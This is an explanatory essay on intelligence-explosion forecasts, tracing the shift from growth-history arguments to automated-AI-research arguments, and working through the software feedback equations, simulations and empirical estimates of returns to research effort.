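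Growth history still appears in that chapter, but only after the discussion of the intelligence explosion. When Aschenbrenner turned to what superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would do to the economy, he reproduced a version of Hanson's list of growth modes. He added a row for superintelligence, with a tentative start in 2030 and question marks for the doubling time. He used the table to make the point that the world has moved to a faster growth rate before, not to predict when AI would arrive or how quickly it would improve. Removing the table would not change his AI forecast, whereas Karnofsky thought in 2021 that his arguments would be somewhat weaker without the historical pattern.

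### The texts of 2025 and 2026

Two papers followed in March 2025 from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. In one, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They illustrated this with the century from 1925 to 2025, asking readers to imagine everything from the first quantum theory to the internet arriving within ten years. In their account, the acceleration comes from rapid growth in AI research labour. A software feedback loop would make it faster, but they expected a century of progress in a decade even without one.

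Two weeks later, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined only the software loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They asked whether AI that had fully automated AI research could keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, using evidence on how fast software had improved and how much research effort this had taken. Davidson had narrowed the question twice in four years, from the world economy in his 2021 report to AI software, chips and spending together in the 2023 report, and then to software alone in the 2025 paper.

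In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario told almost month by month. In early 2026, AI assistants speed up algorithmic progress at a fictional company by 50%. By September 2027 the company's latest system is making that progress about 50 times faster, and superintelligence follows within months. The supporting forecasts estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then shorten each interval according to how much AI speeds up the work. They don't use past world growth in that calculation. The scenario is one possible path among many, and its detail doesn't make it more likely, but it shows how completely the case could rest on automated AI research by 2025.

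The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan and colleagues, brought the argument to people well outside the circle that had developed it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Two others, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, are from the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, known for work on the moral importance of the distant future, is also an author, along with Davidson and Eth.

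The paper claims that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. If it did, it "could be the most consequential technological development in history". That is close to Karnofsky's claim of 2021, but the evidence is different. The paper reviews diminishing returns to research, the supply of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs, but not the long-run growth of the world economy.

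The author list shows that serious researchers accept the possibility, but it is less informative about the strength of the evidence, which the authors call preliminary and sometimes mixed. Many of the texts also share a source. Davidson's 2023 acknowledgements credit Shulman with core ideas and thank Karnofsky, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, for feedback. We should therefore not treat agreement among these writers as several groups reaching the same answer independently.

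The table compares the main texts. Its last column gives the period each one emphasises, though the periods do not all measure the same thing.

| Text | Role of growth history | Role of automated AI research | Period emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's series, 2021 | Evidence that growth could accelerate again | Would make an explosion likelier, but AI as good as human scientists is enough | A century |
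| Davidson's takeoff report, 2023 | None in the calculation, though growth equations remain | Main reason takeoff is short | About 3 years |
| Shulman's interviews, 2023 | Not the starting point | Main mechanism | A few years or less |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Shows that growth has changed speed before | Main mechanism | A decade, with the explosion taking a year or less |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse for Forethought, 2025 | The last century is a unit of measurement | Speeds up progress but is not essential | A decade |
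| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | None in the model | The whole subject | Months |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | None in the forecast | Drives the story | About a year |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Not among the evidence reviewed | The whole subject | Months or less |

### From a century to a few months

The time spans shrank partly because the writers began measuring something different. Karnofsky's century was the period in which the transformation might begin. He never thought it would take a hundred years once it started, and in 2021 he was already talking about fitting 100,000 years of progress into one. The three years in Davidson's report and the months in the later papers are estimates of how long the acceleration lasts, whenever it comes.

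But the expected dates have also moved closer. In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI about an even chance of arriving by 2060. Davidson's 2023 model put the median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks at 2043, ten years earlier than the older framework it built on, partly because it included AI speeding up its own development. In a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). These forecasts concern different milestones, so the gaps between them show only roughly how far expectations have moved.

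Paul Christiano has taken part in both debates. He defended the case for long-run acceleration against Garfinkel, and in 2018 he argued that the transition to advanced AI would probably be gradual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's current view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that within a year someone could have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

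The language has also changed, from talk of a century to talk of an event, which is much shorter. In 2025 Karnofsky told Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that people with all kinds of skills could now help "maybe humanity's most important event ever" go better.

The newer claim implies the older one, because if a few years settle the long-term future, the century that contains them is decisive. The newer claim is also more specific and easier to refute. If humans are still doing most AI research in 2035, Kokotajlo's forecast will have failed, but Karnofsky's claim about the century could still be true.

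### What people say changed their minds

MacAskill is the most striking convert because he had been a prominent sceptic. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said his earlier doubts rested on the outside view, which means judging a case by what usually happens. He had reasoned that we could have lived at any time, so living at the crucial one would be a remarkable coincidence. The pace of progress had also been very stable for a hundred years, so his best guess was that it would stay that way.

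He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since 2017 he had informally tracked which style of reasoning made better predictions, and he thought the inside view, which works from the details of how something happens, had consistently done better. His examples were the early spread of Covid, the timing of the vaccines, solar power and the progress of AI. His second reason was that the evidence about AI had improved. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, which he called "the crucial ability", and researchers had documented fast growth in computing and in the efficiency of algorithms.

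The track record, as MacAskill presents it, is weak evidence. He said he wished he had kept score more formally, and people remember successful predictions, especially their friends', more easily than failed ones. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, did not share many of his new views. The point about AI research is stronger because anyone can look at the test results, though doing well on a test still falls short of doing the job.

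He also gave an argument for a special decade that uses neither growth history nor a feedback loop. Companies are quickly raising their spending on AI from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one. That increase can happen only once, so the next five or ten years should bring unusually large progress.

MacAskill had cited the steady growth of the last hundred years as a reason to doubt that this century would be decisive. Evidence about AI outweighed that doubt, so he did not replace one argument for a decisive century with another.

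Patel's views changed in a similar way. In November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), he described himself as someone who had argued for a year and a half that AI models' weak ability to learn made them less productive. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By the time he wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

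AI's progress in mathematics was an important reason for the shift. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. Patel agreed with Toby Ord that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics, but he thought this weakness would matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding as well as solved problems, while AI companies mostly want to know which training method works better, whether or not anyone can explain why. Persistently testing many well-defined ideas is therefore more valuable to AI companies.

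The comparison is plausible, but a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, while testing whether a new method works at scale may require training a large model. Patel's other evidence comes from inside AI companies and is more directly relevant to AI research.

Karnofsky's statements changed the least, since he added the argument from automated AI research without giving up the one from growth history. In January 2023, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Transformative AI & Most Important Century*, he argued first from growth theory and then by imagining AI that could do all of science. He returned to the subject in August 2025, having joined Anthropic by then, in Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. According to an online digest of that episode, he still said that extrapolating the whole growth trend "would project explosive growth", though one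 could also expect collapse. The digest also reports that he described AI that can do the work of the best human AI research teams as a critical threshold, and guessed that superintelligence would come six to twelve months after human-level AI.

Writers more likely dropped growth history because better evidence became available than because Garfinkel and others had shown how poor the early data were. In 2021 nobody could watch AI do much AI research, so anyone who wanted evidence of a coming acceleration had to look elsewhere, and the long record of growth was available. Once AI systems were writing code and running experiments, writers could measure the process they cared about. In these statements, Davidson described a change in how he thought about bottlenecks, and MacAskill and Patel described changes in AI. None of them gave the poor early data as a reason, though it may have made the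 older argument easier to drop.

### Those who did not move

Some people who expect AI to cause explosive growth never accepted that automated AI research would drive it. The best known are Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which brought more mechanical power but also changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived. They expect very capable AI systems to be one of many contributors to the next acceleration too. Erdil and Matthew Barnett have argued that most of AI's economic value will come from broadly automating work outside research.

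Erdil told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about whether better AI could keep improving AI on a fixed pool of chips and data. He put the chance of such an explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. People who kept to the broader economic argument now differ from those who moved to the one about automated AI research mainly in how much they expect software to achieve by itself.

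## How could AI research done by AI speed itself up?

The software feedback loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about could slow down with each cycle, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. The loop would speed up only if the AI research workforce grew quickly enough to more than make up for the extra work.

### A workforce of copies

A company that trains an AI system as good as one of its researchers gains the equivalent of many researchers, because it can run many copies at once. Training a model takes much more computation than running it, so the chips that trained it can afterwards run a very large number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that number at hundreds of thousands for a leading model in early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

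The number of copies a developer can run rises as companies scale up. Under the usual rule for training language models, a developer with 100 times as much computation makes the model about ten times larger and trains it on about ten times as much data. Each copy then takes ten times as much computation to run, so the developer can use its 100-fold increase to run ten times as many copies.

Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2026. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues counted as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If a day's work took ten times as many tokens, the figure would still be two million, whereas leading companies employ thousands of human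 researchers.

This comparison assumes that AI with expert research ability will need no more computing power than today's AI. At first it might need far more. Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better software reduced the computing power required.

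Partial automation also adds to the workforce. If AI could do 95% of research tasks, human researchers could move to the remaining 5%, which would get 20 times as much human effort as before. That assumes people can switch easily to the tasks AI can't do.

### Acceleration or fizzle

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. Its papers reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies, but the system never becomes more intelligent. The first two papers take two months and double its efficiency, so two copies can then run. The table shows what happens next if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, and what happens if it needs one and a half times as many.

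| Doubling | Copies at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

Research gets harder in both cases. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress speeds up and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If each needed exactly twice as many, the doubled workforce would finish each one in two months, and growth would be exponential. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" for acceleration and "fizzle"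 for slowing down.

AI progress that gradually slows can still be fast at first. Suppose AI takes over all AI research, the first doubling of its software takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would then improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson thought this was roughly comparable to a year of progress in 2025 from software and chips together. The improvement would also start from AI that could already do its developers' work.

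### The growth equation

To replace imaginary papers with something measurable, most writers on the subject use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. At 0.5, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 41%.

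The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed workforce and a β of 1, each doubling of software halves the growth rate. Progress has continued in practice partly because the workforce has kept growing. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so software doubles λ/β times whenever the workforce doubles. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

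Now suppose AI does all the research. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, the number of AI researchers is the amount of computing power, C, times A. Twice as many chips run twice as many copies, and so does software that needs half as much computation. Substituting L = C × A gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, C^λ is constant and only A changes. As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1. The loop accelerates if doubling the workforce more than doubles the software, and doubling the software doubles the workforce. Eth and Davidson's imaginary system has an r of about 0.63 when the papers triple and about 1.71 when they rise by half.

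The derivation assumes that humans contribute nothing and that the supply of chips for experiments never limits research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how the loop could stall even with plenty of AI labour if researchers need more computation for experiments.

### The population loop with copies instead of people

If λ is 1 and β is 0, researchers never get in one another's way and ideas never get harder to find. Software then grows at the rate δL. The number of AI copies rises in proportion to software, so the workforce, L, also grows at a rate proportional to its own size. This is Kremer's equation for population, with AI systems in place of people and more efficient software in place of better farming.

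Each improvement in farming gave a larger boost than an equal improvement in AI software does. On Kremer's generous figure, a 1% improvement in technology supported about 3% more people, whereas a 1% gain in software efficiency allows only about 1% more copies of an AI to run.

But AI copies can be added much faster than people. A child takes around two decades to become a researcher, while a company can start another copy of a program almost at once. AI copies also can't undergo the fall in fertility that ended the acceleration in Kremer's full model. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. If AI did all the research, efficiency gains at the recent pace would increase its workforce as much in months or a few years.

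A company could still choose to run fewer copies, for example because paying customers or experiments need the chips. The size of the workforce comes to depend on how much computing power is available and how its owners use it.

Whether λ is larger than β in software research depends on how much progress AI researchers have made and how much labour it took. Kremer's results would not show this even if he had measured every ancient population perfectly, although the same equation is used for both cases.

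### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) to calculate how quickly such a loop might accelerate. Across three areas of AI research, the estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

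Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly better software halves the computation needed to train a model to a given ability. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After 17 months and about eight and a half doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Much of the acceleration comes late. After a year, progress is not quite three times as fast as at the start, and if the pattern continued, software would become infinitely good in month 19. The 17-month figure therefore depends on the equation holding until shortly before it must fail. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion could involve double-digit rates or higher.

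The calculation is conservative in one respect, because the 4.5 months for the first doubling assumes today's mostly human workforce. If millions of AI researchers joined at once, the first doubling should take less time, and every later one would be proportionally shorter.

The λ of 1.40 is harder to accept. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, so adding researchers makes each one more productive. This conflicts with the usual assumption that researchers duplicate one another's work, a problem Chan and colleagues list among the forces that slow research. A value above 1 is possible, since researchers also learn from one another. But Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers in each area, and if the true workforce grew faster than that count, their estimate of λ would be too high.

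The value of λ affects the date even if r is right, because r is the ratio of λ and β, while the growth rate depends on their difference. The table repeats the calculation for three pairs of values, each starting with a doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Progress is ten times faster after | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
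| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | about 3,700-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months | about 14 million-fold |

With a λ of 0.5, a more conventional value, the tenfold speed-up takes more than three and a half years. The last column may matter even more than the dates, because software can't improve forever on the same chips. If software has to improve 14 million-fold before progress is ten times faster, the loop is much more likely to hit a limit first. So with an r above 1, progress would accelerate at first, but it might not become dramatically faster before it slowed down.

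### How far the acceleration might go

Eth and Davidson had mostly asked whether progress would accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how dramatic the acceleration would be by adding a limit on how good software can get and running many simulations with different inputs.

Their simulation begins when a company has AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's supply of chips then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe or to let people catch up. Four inputs determine the result:

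| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because AI copies get in one another's way and share the same chips for experiments. Five AI researchers' answers to a survey implied that software progress would become about ten times faster, or 28 times faster when the survey asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a central estimate of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

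The input p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when labour doubles. It has the same role as λ did earlier, but it also allows for experiments. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, though they knew of no good evidence for its value. They also assumed that labour accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the other half, which gives a p of 0.3.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a ceiling on the efficiency of AI training by comparing it with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations in its first 30 years, and that training the first AI able to do all AI research might take 10^28. If 10^24 is enough for a person to become an expert, training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Their range is 100 to a million times.

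Davidson and Houlden then guessed how far human learning is from the best possible. People spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work, don't live long enough to read everything useful, and cannot copy what they know into another brain. They thought these and other limits left room for a further improvement of 10,000 to ten billion times. Combining the two ranges puts the ceiling between a million and 10^16 times the starting efficiency. They called this input a massive uncertainty and acknowledged that such gains would be much bigger than any on record.

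In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore stops accelerating when r reaches 1, well before software stops improving. The results were:

| AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

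Davidson and Houlden measured gains in years of overall AI progress. They credited half of recent progress to more computing power, so three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years of software improvement at the old pace. They thought AI would not make 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how it works.

With the middle inputs, the feedback loop adds little speed. r starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. That takes about seven doublings, and Davidson and Houlden count four doublings as a year of progress. By then, progress is less than 20% faster than at the start of the simulation. Nearly all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the loop mainly keeps that speed from fading quickly. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires more favorable inputs, with a distant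 ceiling and an r that stays high until software gets close to it.

Once AI matches human researchers, making even three years of progress in one year would be a large change. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to the first version of ChatGPT. A similar advance from that starting point would take AI well past human researchers.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version where AI speeds up research gradually instead of all at once. The chance of making three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of making ten years' progress rose to about a third, probably because this version started with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. They described the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. Still, the model shows that r being above 1 is very different from AI progress becoming ten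 times faster.

### Why the curve need not reach infinity

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what the equations leave out. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A in the automated equation, 1 + λ − β, while the other papers use it for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, and both are about 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' numbers. But when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.36, the ratio is still 1.39 and Ord's r is only 1.14.

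Ord's example of growth that keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity is dA/dt = A log A. The time needed to reach a level A grows as log log A, which rises extremely slowly but without limit, so reaching infinity would take infinite time. If dA/dt were A² instead, the time needed would be finite.

Such growth is still very fast. The number of doublings doubles in each period, so a software level that starts at 2 reaches 4, then 16, then 256, then 65,536. This could arise if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because everyone learned a little from everyone else. Ord thinks this would happen only under a narrow range of conditions, since duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily slow growth below this rate.

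A more serious objection is that the growth equation ignores the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made the AI that found it slightly better. In reality, a company has to design, train and test the next system. If this always takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve generations in a year. Each one improves A by a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are.

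Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the improvements add up to more than any limit. Otherwise, the size of each improvement hardly matters. If the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total is infinite, and A never reaches infinity at a finite date, however large the improvements are. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the total is finite, and A reaches infinity even when every generation adds the same small amount.

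In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early model of how AI research could speed itself up. He supposed that AIs did the research needed to double computer speeds, and that faster computers made them think faster. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months. The time per doubling would shrink toward zero, so speed would become infinite after four years.

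Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but those gains should soon run out unless the model itself changes. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. AI could shorten all of these processes, but each probably has a minimum duration.

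In the 17-month calculation, such a minimum could matter by the third doubling, which takes less than three months. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. The acceleration could continue only if training became faster, each new model brought more than one doubling, or companies found ways to improve models between training runs.

If generation times reach a minimum, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over the work and shortens each generation, and growth is super-exponential only during this phase. Once generations can get no shorter, growth may become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches a ceiling.

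This makes early warning signs hard to interpret. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on forever, it would still be finite on every date, though its early growth could easily be mistaken for a path to infinity. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole path, and researchers can measure only the part that has already happened.

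An intelligence explosion could still be fast despite Ord's objections. He points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, the world would get a decade of progress every year. His objections greatly weaken forecasts that rely on the final part of a hyperbolic curve. They weaken Davidson and Houlden's results much less, because those results include a ceiling and most of the speed in them comes from the initial jump.

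### More workers or smarter ones

Replacing L with C × A measures AI labour by the number of AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many researchers, each as able as before. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says an important gap remains because nobody has used these equations to model intelligence itself. Good's original argument was about machines that design more intelligent machines, which is different from running the same machine on less compute.

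Ord thinks the models may still give a rough lower bound. AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper, and would presumably do whichever helped more. Chan and colleagues account for greater ability by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in direct proportion to software quality, which they call potentially questionable. This may well underestimate the effect of greater ability. If no number of mediocre researchers can do what one genius does, a gain in ability is worth more than an equal gain in the number of researchers.

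Eth and Davidson deal with the problem by defining a doubling of software to include any gain in ability that speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This keeps the equation consistent but makes A difficult to measure, since someone has to work out how many extra copies a smarter model is equivalent to.

There may be no natural scale for intelligence. Chess programs have improved by a fairly steady number of points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Their odds of beating a particular opponent have grown exponentially over the same period, because the Elo scale is logarithmic in those odds. If AI ability has no correct scale either, the same progress could be accelerating on one measure and steady on another.

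Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose researchers track how long an AI system works, on average, before making a mistake. Once it stops making mistakes on the tasks they set, that average becomes infinite, even though its accuracy has only risen to 100%. The system could still be bad at work the researchers haven't tested, such as coming up with a new line of research.

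## Do research gains outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas?

A software feedback loop speeds up only while r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, meaning that doubling the effort more than doubles the quality of the software. Nobody can observe r directly, so researchers infer it by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. Economists did this for other technologies before anyone tried it for AI.

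### Eighteen times as many researchers

In most fields, a researcher today adds less to the rate of progress than one did a few decades ago. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found this in almost every area they studied. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

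In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Research productivity, the growth rate of chip density divided by that number, fell by about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, yet yields were growing more slowly by the end of that period. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

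Research productivity can fall steeply even when r is far above 1, so these figures are less bad for self-improving AI than they look. From 1971 to 2014, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled more than 21 times. Each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of density, which makes r about 5. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because research effort grew so fast and used up ideas more quickly. For the whole American economy, r is only about 0.3.

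Neither number applies directly to a software feedback loop. Chan and colleagues point out that research spending pays for equipment as well as people. In the loop, labour grows while the stock of chips stays roughly the same, so r should be lower than a figure based on total spending.

### The first estimates for software

To estimate r for AI, researchers usually measure software quality by the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If the methods of 2025 need a third as much as those of 2024, software quality has tripled. They estimate research effort with a proxy, such as the number of people publishing in the field. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort.

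Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho made the first such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each update raises its rating. According to Epoch AI's summary, the three researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly more than one standard error below 1, so chess is weak evidence against an acceleration. Chess is also an unusual case, because effort is measured in experiments instead of people.

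They had much less data on four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of software for solving problems in logic and optimisation. For each, they had only one average rate of progress over several years. They started with a wide range of possible values for r and used that rate to narrow it, so the estimates depend heavily on the starting range. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but not by a statistically significant margin. They gave more weight to chess. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, later summarised the software estimates as an r of about 1.25.

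### Ho and Whitfill's two methods

Ho and Whitfill used the same method in 2025 and added language models, the systems most relevant to the argument. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values well below 1, while the interval for language models has a lower end just above 1. Ho and Whitfill describe their measure of effort as a count of papers, but Chan and colleagues describe it as a count of authors.

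They also tried a method that doesn't involve papers. They looked at OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute since late 2022, when the company released ChatGPT. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year. In continuous annual rates, those are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending, and they used that share to weight the two inputs:

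r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The table puts these results beside the older ones.

| Technology | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | Research spending, adjusted for wages | about 0.3 |
| Stockfish chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | Staff and compute | about 0.96 |
| Computer vision | Papers | 0.73–2.09 (90% interval) |
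| Reinforcement learning | Papers | 0.38–2.71 (90% interval) |
| Language models | Papers | 1.07–3.21 (90% interval) |
| Computer chips | Research spending, adjusted for wages | about 5 |

One of the two estimates for language models is above 1 and the other is below it, but changing a single input raises the lower one above 1. Chan and colleagues assumed that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which is faster than Ho and Whitfill assumed. If staff and compute grew as before, that rate raises the OpenAI figure from 0.96 to 1.6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise argues that some earlier analyses assumed too little software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

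None of these figures accounts for the fact that AI researchers would have to share a fixed stock of chips for experiments. Under one simple assumption about this limit, Ho and Whitfill would divide every estimate of r by three, which would put them all below 1.

### Gains that came from bigger computers

All the AI estimates come from years when companies were rapidly increasing their computing power, and some of what looks like software progress may be an effect of that growth. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern model, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach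 the same performance. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold, and all of them together less than tenfold. Even with estimates from other studies for changes they hadn't tested, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more at larger scale. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017's models. The other invention was a better way to divide computation between making a model larger and giving it more data. By their extrapolation, these two inventions account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct,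 counted in doublings.

The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If an invention's benefit increases with scale, measured efficiency will keep rising for years after the invention, even if nobody discovers anything else. That growth would stop if the stock of chips were fixed, so estimates from this period overstate r.

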